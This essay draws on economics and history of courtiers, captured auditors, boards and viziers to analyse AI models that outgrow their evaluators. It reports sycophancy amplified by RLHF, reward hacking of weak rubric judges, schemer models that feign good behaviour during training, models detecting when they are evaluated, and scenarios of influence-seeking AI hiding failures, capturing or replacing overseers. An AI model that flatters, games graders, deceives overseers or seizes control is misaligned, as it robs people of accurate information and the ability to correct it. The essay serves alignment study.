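# Courtiers, Captured Auditors and Gamed Targets: What Human Approval-Seekers Suggest About AI That Outgrows Its Evaluators

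## What it means to please an evaluator, and how an agent can outgrow one

An approval-seeker is an agent (a person, an institution or an AI model) that tries to win the good opinion of whoever judges it, whether or not the judge benefits. Its evaluator is the person or body whose judgement decides its reward, survival or promotion, such as a king for his courtiers or an inspectorate for a headteacher. Doing the job well is usually the easiest way to win an evaluator's good opinion, and in those cases an approval-seeker behaves like an honest worker. The two behave differently when the evaluator cannot tell good work from work that only looks good.

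Developers of AI models face this problem as evaluators. They train models by rewarding what people, or other AI models, approve of, and the models grow more capable much faster than the people do. Courts, companies and government offices have long dealt with capable approval-seekers. Their history offers some evidence of what such agents do as their advantage over their evaluators grows, though the comparison is weaker where an AI far exceeds its overseers.

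### How models learn from approval

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on scores for its responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely.

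The ratings come from several sources. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a second model, called a "reward model", to predict such choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. For open-ended work such as medical advice, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

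Training of this kind strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when the result is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. In an invented example, a model agrees with the user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and the agreeing answers earn one point more than the corrections. Agreement then rises to about 40% with β at 1, and to about 83% with β at 3. If the corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to about 1% with β at 3. Whether training increases sycophancy therefore depends on which answers earn more reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in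 which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The human raters whose judgments shape such scores may find agreement kinder, or may share the user's mistake.

This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery on purpose. In a simulated training run, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait that was not part of the reward still spread if it was correlated with quality, though a trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

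OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made matters worse. The model had done well on the company's standard tests and trial users had liked it, but a few expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

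AI judges, too, sometimes credit answers they should reject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions under a weak judge and had three stronger models regrade the answers. At regular points, they took the criteria that the weak judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often the criterion asked for two things and the answer supplied only one. When the model was trained under a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. Even then, judges who read the answers without the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers covered more ground but were less accurate and less concise.

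Plesner and colleagues had more encouraging results. They trained small models under a range of judges, and found that models trained with two low-cost choices of judge scored on average only one to three points lower than those trained with the best judge, although very weak judges could do real harm. But stronger judges gave the final scores using the same kind of rubric, so the study would have missed a fault in the rubric itself.

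A measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it, a general pattern that economists and social scientists call Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had hoped to steer the economy using a statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money in circulation. Goodhart remarked that such regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. One way this happens is gaming, which means raising the score without making the improvement it is meant to show. Detecting gaming requires an independent check, a measurement of the truth that the party being evaluated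 neither pays for nor controls. The panel of stronger models came close to being such a check, at least for the weak judge's mistakes.

### The eight-year-old heir

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, presents the problem as a story about hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult to trust. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would, such as choosing schools and arranging trips to the dentist. The child has no CVs or references and can judge applicants only by the interviews and trials an eight-year-old can think up. Because the child is so rich, all sorts of people apply.

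Some of the applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy for now or satisfies the letter of an instruction. The rest are schemers, who have their own plans for the money and power.

Cotra considers several tests the child might try. The child could ask all the candidates to explain their strategies and choose the one that makes most sense. But a strategy that makes sense to an eight-year-old may ruin the company, and a schemer will say whatever gets the job. The child could instead choose the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own, but that adult would either run the company on a child's judgement or be pretending. The most serious test is a work trial, in which each candidate takes charge for a while and the child compares the results. It fails because the child sees only how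 things appear to go. During the trial, a saint behaves well out of care for the child, a sycophant to earn praise, and a schemer to get the job. The trial may even favour the wrong candidate. In a 2023 interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Cotra pointed out that the saint will admit to a bad quarter while the others hide theirs, and the child may conclude that the others run companies better.

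The child stands for the people who train a powerful model. The hiring stands for training, which searches through an enormous number of possible models and keeps one that scores well. Like the child, the trainers judge mostly by outward behaviour.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because job applicants arrive as adults, whereas training forms a model from the beginning, when it is still less able than its trainers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some researchers find this reassuring. A child whose parents catch it most of the time may grow up believing that going behind people's backs doesn't work, and may keep that belief even once it could get away with more. Others reply that if evaluators make a mistake even once in 10,000 cases, a model that exploits the mistakes will outscore one that does not. Cotra herself worried that evaluators make these mistakes systematically, catching crude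 deceptions and missing subtle ones, so training may teach a model some general dislike of deceit along with a taste for the kinds that work. Her 2021 essay also records a more basic objection, that the cast of characters is too human and that models may act largely out of habit or for narrow aims, with no long-term plans.

### Approval as a means and as an end

A schemer wants approval as a means to something else, while a sycophant wants it for its own sake. Aristotle made much the same distinction in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, where he called someone who tries to be pleasant with no ulterior motive obsequious, and someone who does it for money, or for what money buys, a flatterer. Two guests might give their host the same compliment on his dreadful wine, one because he hopes for a loan and the other only because he can't bear the host to think badly of him.

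A model's motives are also hard to infer from its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study calls this trait terminal when approval is the model's final goal and instrumental when approval protects some other goal. The definition covers both because they look alike under oversight. A reward-seeking model also behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' real intention, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

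The motives matter when the evaluator loses power over the agent. Once the first guest has his loan, he can say what he thinks of the wine. Højmark and colleagues note that an instrumental reward-seeker likewise has no reason to keep satisfying a grader that can no longer affect what the reward-seeker cares about. The second guest still needs the host's good opinion, and it is harder to predict what he would do to secure it if nothing constrained him. Cotra argues that a powerful enough sycophant might deceive, coerce or even replace the person whose praise it wants.

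Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, observed that real people are hardly ever pure sycophants, because they have families and projects and care about more than approval. Evidence about courtiers and auditors is therefore mostly evidence about people who seek approval as a means to other ends.

### Four advantages and six responses

An agent can outgrow its evaluator in four ways, as an invented example shows. A young man enters a king's service as a junior secretary and owes the king everything. After some years he alone reads the ambassadors' letters, which gives him an advantage of *information*. He also comes to understand taxes and war loans better than the king ever will, which gives him an advantage of *skill*. Even if the king read every letter, he still could not tell whether the secretary's advice was sound. The bankers will lend only to the secretary, which gives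 him the advantage of the king's *dependence*. Finally, the secretary takes command of the palace guard, which gives him *force*.

Now the king wants a war that the adviser thinks unwinnable. The adviser may *go on pleasing* him, praising the plan as he would have when he was a secretary, but more persuasively. He may *hide or filter information*, passing on the letters that report the enemy's weakness and burning the rest. If the royal council asks awkward questions about the cost, he may *choose his evaluator* by persuading the king to hand oversight of the war to a young prince who admires the adviser. He may *control his evaluator* by deciding who gets an audience, paying the king's gambling debts and letting the king know what would happen if he stopped. The king still gives or withholds approval, but the adviser decides which. He may *disregard* the king and make peace on his own authority.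 Or he may *replace* the king with an infant nephew or take the throne himself.

An adviser may combine several of these responses or spend his whole life on the first, rather than move through them in order. Which ones are worth using also depends on his motive. If he wants estates, he loses little by disregarding the king once he can seize them himself. But an adviser who wants the king's good opinion would lose it by disregarding him, though he can still get it from a king he controls or a new king who adores him. The following sections sort their evidence by these advantages and responses.

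### Who is who in an audit

Auditors complicate the scheme because they are both evaluators and evaluated. They inspect a company's books on behalf of investors and the public, who cannot do so themselves. But the company pays the auditor's fee and can switch to another firm, so it also evaluates the auditor. An auditor who passes doubtful accounts to keep the client is both an approval-seeker and a captured evaluator, meaning one that has come to serve those it is meant to judge.

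In the comparison with AI, the company resembles a model that has outgrown its evaluator, and the auditor resembles the human overseer. The company wants a clean opinion, knows its own books better than the auditor does, and controls the auditor's income.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show what a self-interested agent would do under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Experiments can show that changing an evaluator's independence or power over the agent changes behaviour, though usually over short periods and for modest stakes. Market data, such as credit ratings and audit fees, record choices people made with real money at stake, but seldom separate the wish to please from other influences. Administrative records can show that a score rose while the thing it measured did not, provided that someone kept an independent check, but they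 reveal little about motive. Historical accounts include cases of force and usurpation that no experimenter could arrange, but readers can't use them to estimate how common such cases were, because chroniclers had more to write about treacherous ministers than about unremarkable ones.

Tests of AI models examine the agents in question directly, but only while people can still test and retrain them, and the models may detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

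## Economic models of yes-men, powerful executives and disloyal ministers

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Most of their models concern ordinary employment, where the employer cannot see how hard employees work. A few deal with agents who tell the principal what she wants to hear, bargain for weaker supervision or try to overthrow her. All of these models are greatly simplified. The economist Konstantin Sonin, who helped write one about dictators, called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). Like the models of the atom taught in school, it gives a rough idea of how things work but is little use for exact forecasts.

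### Pay that depends on agreement

Suppose a worker studies the prospects of a new product and reports to his superior. She cannot directly measure how carefully he worked, so she compares his report with her own opinion. This makes some sense, because if both have looked at the same market, their conclusions should be fairly close, whereas a worker who did no research will often be far off. If his pay rises with her approval, he has a reason to do the research, but also to find out what she already thinks and move his report towards it. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how the firm's need to make people work gives them a reason to conform.

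An example much cruder than Prendergast's model shows the mechanism. The worker's research suggests that the product will sell 10,000 units, but a remark in the corridor suggests that his superior expects 14,000. His pay depends only on how close his report comes to her opinion, so he reports his best guess of that opinion. The guess is 10,000 + 4,000k, where k is the reliability of the remark, from 0 to 1. If the remark is worthless (k = 0), his own research is the best guide to what she thinks, and he reports 10,000. He reports 12,000 if k is 0.5 and 13,600 if k is 0.9.

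She learns less from his report the better he can read her. If his research had pointed to 6 instead of 10, his report would fall by the full 4 with a worthless hint, by 2 with k at 0.5, and by only 0.4 with k at 0.9, from 13.6 to 13.2. She could work back to his real estimate if she knew exactly what hint he had picked up, but any mistake about the hint throws her off more as k rises. A mistake of one unit puts her reconstruction out by one unit when k is 0.5 and by nine when k is 0.9.

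Prendergast found that a firm in this position may do best to give up incentive pay. A worker on a flat salary has no reason to flatter his superior, though he has less reason to work hard. The wish to conform also makes superiors more likely to make decisions themselves instead of leaving them to the people with the information. Developers who train a language model on people's ratings have no exact equivalent of the flat salary, because the ratings shape the model. They can only approximate it by training less strongly on the ratings, which means a lower β in the formula of Shapira and colleagues.

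Other economists have disputed how serious the conflict between effort and honesty is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a better contract gets the worker to both make the effort and report truthfully, at no loss to the firm. So subjective evaluation need not produce yes-men. But whoever designs the contract needs a good idea of what the worker might know and how he might have learned it, so an evaluator who understands little of the agent's work is poorly placed to write one.

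An adviser may also shade the truth without being paid to agree. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the principal's preferences among the proposals but doesn't care what the principal could gain by rejecting them all. Suppose an engineer must recommend one of two bridge designs to a town council that could also spend the money on something else. She knows that the plain design is slightly better, but expects the council to reject it and accept the handsome one. She recommends the handsome one, although she and the council would both be happier with the plain one. Her advice is slanted even though she is close to being one of Cotra's saints. If the council had no other good use for the money, she could be frank. Che and colleagues found that this pandering persists even under the best rules a principal could write without using payments.

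### How a successful chief executive gets a weaker board

Prendergast's worker cannot choose who judges him, but a chief executive may have some say. Shareholders rely on a board of directors to watch the chief executive and dismiss a bad one. In practice, the directors negotiate with the chief executive, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies on the board. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modelled this bargaining in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, the chief executive's bargaining power comes from how able he seems compared with his potential replacements.

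*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes the model in steps. The board first revises its opinion of the chief executive based on the company's performance. It may then dismiss him or bargain with him over his future salary and the board's membership. Next, the board decides whether to pay for a further inquiry into his ability, which a more independent board is more likely to do. If the inquiry turns out badly for him, the board can still replace him. Profits in the final period depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

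The chief executive already has the job and enjoys having it, so further inquiry can only hurt him. If his record is good enough to give him bargaining power, he can ask for more money, a friendlier board or both. The directors will concede a friendlier board more readily than higher pay. They start with the degree of independence they consider best, so a small reduction does little harm, whereas every extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar.

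Suppose, for example, that replacing an independent director with a friend is worth $5 million to the chief executive each time. The first replacement costs the company $1 million through weaker supervision, the second a further $3 million and the third a further $5 million. Each time the board wants to give him something worth $5 million, it can raise his pay by that amount or accept another friend. It will accept the first two friends because each costs less than the pay rise, but the third costs the same.

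The directors in this model knowingly give up some vigilance to keep a chief executive they have good reason to value, and nobody deceives anyone. But if his early success was mostly luck, the weaker board is less likely to find out later. Adams and colleagues cite several studies of real boards whose findings broadly fit the model. In the terms of the previous section, an agent whose evaluator depends on his skill uses that advantage to help choose who evaluates him next.

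Adams and colleagues also describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which the chief executive controls what the board learns. Only he can see how much a project is likely to earn. Able chief executives come up with good projects more often, so the board might decide to dismiss anyone who launches nothing. A chief executive with no good project would then launch a bad one, unless it was bad enough to outweigh the benefit of keeping his job. The board may put up with some of this, because it at least learns something about his ability from a bad project's results.

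Another model in the survey, by Vincent Warther, shows how a board can stay silent even when its members have doubts. Each director receives private information about the chief executive. A director who reports bad news may lose their seat if most of the others disagree, so directors have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

However, a weaker evaluator is sometimes better. Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez considered a chief executive who can make a demanding effort for the company. If the board is strong enough to dismiss him at will, it can use that threat to take back whatever he gains from the effort, and because he knows this, he doesn't make it. A weaker board, which can dismiss him only when a replacement would clearly do better, gives him a reason to make the effort.

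### Viziers who know when treason pays

A dictator has to allow for the possibility that a minister will help to kill him, a risk that employers seldom face from a chief executive. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Sonin argue that a competent minister is dangerous because he can tell when treason is likely to succeed.

Suppose a ruler's enemies ask his vizier for help, and half of them are strong enough to win. If the vizier joins a strong enemy, he gains 100. If he joins a weak one, the plot fails and the ruler punishes him, so he loses 150. He gains nothing by staying loyal. A dull vizier who can't tell strong enemies from weak ones would lose 25 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. A clever vizier who is no greedier but judges correctly 80% of the time would gain 50 on average by joining an enemy he believes to be strong, so he does. He judges half of the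 enemies to be strong and is right about 80% of those, so 40% of all approaches bring the ruler down.

A secure ruler can still employ a clever vizier, while a vulnerable ruler does better with a mediocre one. If only one enemy in ten is strong, only 31% of the enemies the clever vizier judges to be strong really are, and he would lose 73 on average by committing treason. He therefore stays loyal, and the ruler benefits from his talent.

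Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains the same preference by the subordinate's prospects without the dictator. In his model, the subordinate repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, and the dictator's chance of survival depends on that choice. A competent subordinate has better prospects elsewhere, so he has less reason to protect the dictator. The dictator therefore gains from choosing subordinates who would have poor prospects without him.

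But mediocre advisers give poor advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theory of how a dictatorship can decay as a result. Repression makes the ruler less likely to lose power, but it also means he has more to lose if he does. He then puts even more weight on loyalty and less on competence, so his decisions get worse. Bad decisions lead to more repression, and the cycle repeats. The disasters Egorov and Sonin have in mind include Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation of farming, which better-informed subordinates had no chance of preventing.

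### When the agent can become the principal

Egorov and Sonin's vizier can only help an outsider to seize the throne. In a model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, he can seize it himself. In an early version, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) observed that economists had always taken for granted who was the principal and who was the agent. The law upholds an employer's position, but a dictator has nobody above him to uphold his. He may treat an adviser's resignation as treachery and imprison or kill him, so a coup can be the adviser's only alternative to staying. The possibility of a coup also protects the adviser, since it gives the dictator a reason to keep his promises.

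The three presented a later version in January 2026 at *Models of Autocracy*, an American Economic Association conference session. As in the earlier version, a competent adviser brings the ruler more wealth and power but also has a better chance of overthrowing him. Competence also makes the throne more attractive to the adviser, because someone who is good at preventing coups can expect to keep it longer. A successful usurper then has to decide whether to take on an adviser of his own, and faces the same danger.

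Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* names the three resulting kinds of relationship after historical rulers and ministers. A one-round example with invented numbers reproduces all three. Holding power is worth 100. To keep an adviser loyal, the ruler must give him as much as he could expect from a coup, which is 100 multiplied by his chance of success. That chance is twice as high against a bumbling ruler as against an average one, and half as high against a capable one. The last three columns show what the ruler gains by hiring each adviser, after subtracting the amount needed to keep him loyal.

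| Adviser | Value of his work | Chance of a successful coup against an average ruler | Gain to a bumbling ruler | Gain to an average ruler | Gain to a capable ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 10 | 6% | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| Middling | 30 | 20% | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Brilliant | 48 | 40% | −32 | 8 | 28 |

The bumbling ruler loses by hiring anyone, so he governs alone. Gehlbach calls this the Idi Amin Principle. Amin had no regular right-hand man in his eight years ruling Uganda and often served as his own minister of defence. A ruler may also govern alone because his office is too tempting. If holding power were worth 200, the average ruler's figures would match the bumbling ruler's, so he would hire nobody either.

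In the example as it stands, the average ruler picks the middling adviser. This is the Molotov Principle, named after Stalin's minister Vyacheslav Molotov. Trotsky called him "mediocrity personified", which Gehlbach thinks was too harsh, though Molotov was less capable than Trotsky. The capable ruler hires the brilliant adviser, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, who served him for most of his presidency and later succeeded him. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptional, since the right adviser must also be available at the right time.

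These regimes illustrate the theory but don't test it, because Gehlbach and his colleagues chose them to fit. The theory does give a reason to think that the danger of an agent's competence depends mainly on how competent the principal is, so a brilliant adviser who is worth employing for one ruler can be ruinous for another.

### What a hidden action costs

Economists use the term "agency rent" for part of what a principal loses by delegating. It is what the agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden effort with a gold mine, and the same example can also show where a rent comes from.

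The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. Hard work raises his chance of finding gold from one-third to two-thirds, but the employer can't see whether he works hard. Suppose he would need $30 to make up for the effort (this figure is not from Rauba and colleagues). If the employer could watch him, she would pay him $30. Because she can't, she has to offer a bonus for finding gold. Hard work adds one-third to his chance of getting the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $90 to make up for the effort. He then receives $60 on average, which is $30 more than he needs to make up for the effort. This extra $30 is his agency rent. The employer still makes $1,440 on average, compared with $1,000 from an unpaid miner who makes no effort.

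The rent also depends on the miner's bargaining position. If several miners had savings and could bid for the job, they would offer up to $30 for it and the rent would disappear. Imperfect monitoring therefore makes rents possible but does not guarantee them.

### Christiano's account of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control of the future to far more capable agents without any single machine taking the world by surprise. He begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for can't use trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

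Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to favour whatever people can measure. A police force might first reduce complaints by preventing crime, but eventually it would do so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Investors would own increasingly valuable companies but would depend on advisers who manipulated them into believing that their money was having the effects they wanted. For a while people would notice such problems and correct the measures. Later the system would become too complicated to correct without automated help that was itself directed at measurable goals. Meanwhile people would get richer, so even thoughtful observers might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

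Christiano's other worry is AI systems that seek influence. Like Cotra's schemers, they would please their trainers to gain power, so rewarding systems that seemed nice would not remove them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Like some of the researchers Cotra described, he was somewhat reassured that training shapes a model while it is still fairly simple. But once a model was sophisticated enough to benefit from strategy, seeking influence a little more might improve its score as much as understanding its task better.

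Anyone who wants to suppress influence-seeking systems has to know something the systems don't. Once people can no longer outthink the systems, they have to automate the policing, and the automated police may seek influence too. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless as long as that served them. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Or there might be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders would give an order one day and find that nothing happened.

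### The twelve-year-old monarch

The economist Robin Hanson thought this scenario fit poorly with what economists know about delegation. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) starts from the idea that agency problems grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents become twice as productive, the principal gains about twice as much from them and loses about twice as much to rents and failures, so she still comes out ahead. As Hanson read him, Christiano feared that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up catastrophically worse off than before.

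Hanson wrote that he knew of nothing in the economic literature to show that smarter agents cause more trouble, "all else equal". Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of their knowledge and actions, when results reveal less about effort, when agents are harder to replace and when they can coordinate more easily. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents those agents earn are typically modest.

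Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable agents would leave the child worse off on average, and Hanson suspected the opposite. The example closely resembles Cotra's eight-year-old heir, but Cotra focused on whether the child could tell good candidates from bad ones, while Hanson asked whether making all the candidates more capable would hurt the child. He put the burden of argument on those who thought AI would be radically different from the agents in the literature. He also thought it was too early to work on the problem, which was a stronger point in 2019 than it is now that developers have capable AI agents to study.

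Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature in 2020, with help from several economists, and concluded that it was much less informative about AI than Hanson supposed. Christiano told them that his scenario did not require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them and gradually acquire more influence than people had. The worst harm would come later, when they used that influence. Economists' models cover what an agent gains from a job but not what it does with the proceeds. If a worker bought a gun with his wages and shot his employer, for example, economists would not count the employer's loss as an agency rent.

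Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely describe an agent more capable than its principal. After a long search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. When economists model a difference in ability, they are usually studying firms that exploit their customers, so they make the principal the cleverer party. A small change in a model's assumptions can also produce a very different best contract, so results for one kind of job may not carry over to another.

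Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson illustrated what this assumption leaves out with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The people hadn't foreseen this, so they hadn't forbidden it. A model in which the principal foresees every action can't show how likely such an accident is.

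The usual models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson considered this reasonable as long as AI systems were about as capable as people, and argued that people would stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. That would be reassuring only if people discovered in time that they couldn't enforce the agreements, and could still manage without the systems.

Hanson replied in the comments on their work. He denied calling the literature strong evidence against Christiano and repeated that he had only said where the burden of argument lay. He also objected that any theory can be criticized for having unproven assumptions and conclusions that are sensitive to them. He argued that employers often fail to foresee what their workers will do, so if models without such surprises explained real workplaces badly, economists would have good reason to include them.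 Either surprises from AI would be quite different in kind or scale, or they would be worth modeling. He thought people who believed the latter should build such a model.

Carlier and Davidson answered that a sudden, very large gap in intelligence would make the surprises different in scale. They also doubted that models would help, because the economists they had consulted thought the conclusions followed almost immediately from the assumptions about the principal's ignorance. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply-and-demand models, which economists still find useful.

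### When a smarter agent is worse

Much of the disagreement depends on Hanson's phrase "all else equal", as the gold mine example shows. If the miner gets better at finding gold, the employer gains, as Hanson would expect. But suppose the miner learns to pass off an empty pit as a rich one, and so can collect the bonus half the time without working. Hard work now raises his chance of the bonus only from one-half to two-thirds. The employer has to double the bonus to $180 to keep him working, and the miner's rent triples to $90. If he can fake gold two-thirds of the time, no bonus will make him work.

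An employer who understands this can stop offering the bonus and be no worse off than if she had never tried it. Losses in such models tend to be modest mainly because the principal can foresee a bad bargain and refuse it. An employer who doesn't know that gold can be faked will keep offering the old $90 bonus. She pays an average of $60 to a man who does nothing, while her records show a productive mine. A more intelligent agent might therefore help or harm her, depending on whether it uses its intelligence mainly to do the work or to shape the evidence she judges it by.

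Even if intelligence did no harm by itself, several of the conditions on Hanson's own list may also change as AI becomes more capable, and those changes might do harm. Rauba and colleagues describe how much an AI agent can hide from a supervisor, which may be a person or another AI. The agent reads material that the supervisor never sees. It is hard to tell from the numbers inside the model why it acts as it does, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. Copying lets developers replace one agent with another cheaply, which should reduce rents, but copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than people do.

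In the models of dictatorship, the agent's ability is itself a cause of trouble. Egorov and Sonin's clever vizier betrays his ruler in circumstances where a dull one would stay loyal. This is an exception to Hanson's statement about the literature, but it doesn't bear out Christiano's fears, because the rulers in these models anticipate the danger and hire someone less able. They give up some of the benefits of a better adviser, and they usually survive. Competing AI developers, however, are under pressure to offer the most capable model they can.

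The theory of Gehlbach, Luo and Pantoja also avoids two of the faults that Carlier and Davidson found in older models, because it allows the ruler to be less competent than his adviser and assumes that no court enforces their agreement. Under these conditions the losses need not stay in proportion to the value of the work. In the example above, an average ruler gains 8 from a brilliant adviser, while a bumbling one would lose 32. But the bumbling ruler can foresee this loss, because he is a good judge of how dangerous each candidate would be, even though he is weak in a struggle for power. He can always choose to govern alone.

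A real twelve-year-old monarch might have neither of these protections. The child may be unable to tell a brilliant regent from a middling one, or a loyal one from a traitor, and a kingdom whose ruler is too young to govern has to have a regent. Hanson's example therefore includes a principal who can neither judge the agent nor do without one, and these models leave out both conditions. In Christiano's scenario, people would have reached the same position by the time it became very difficult to reduce their dependence on machines they no longer understood.

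## Experiments that change the evaluator's independence or hold

A principal who cannot judge an agent's work can have an expert inspect it. A child monarch might send an accountant to check the regent's books. But if the regent picks and pays the accountant, the accountant has more reason to please the regent than the child. Economists and psychologists have studied arrangements like this by changing them, or by finding places where the law had changed them. Some gave inspectors more independence from the people they inspect. Others looked at what agents do once an evaluator has lost its hold over them, or once they have more power over other people.

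### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat contains the country's two most polluted industrial clusters. In 1996 the state's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in the chimney smoke and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

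The court foresaw some of the danger, so audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

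Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half the plants under the old system and put the rest under a reform with four parts. Each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a set fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

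The backchecks were an independent check on the auditors. The colleges that did them were not eligible to audit these plants, so they had no customers to lose by reporting unwelcome results.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne dust, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported 73% of these plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a low one. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audits under the old system falsely reported that a plant was within the limit.

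The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors working under it still placed 39% of the plants in the narrow band for dust, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself to test whether the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a plant within the limit when it worked under the reform. A stricter comparison, which also allows for what the engineers measured at each plant, points the same way but is less certain because it covers far fewer readings. So the firms could do honest work, and whether they did depended heavily on who had hired them and who might check.

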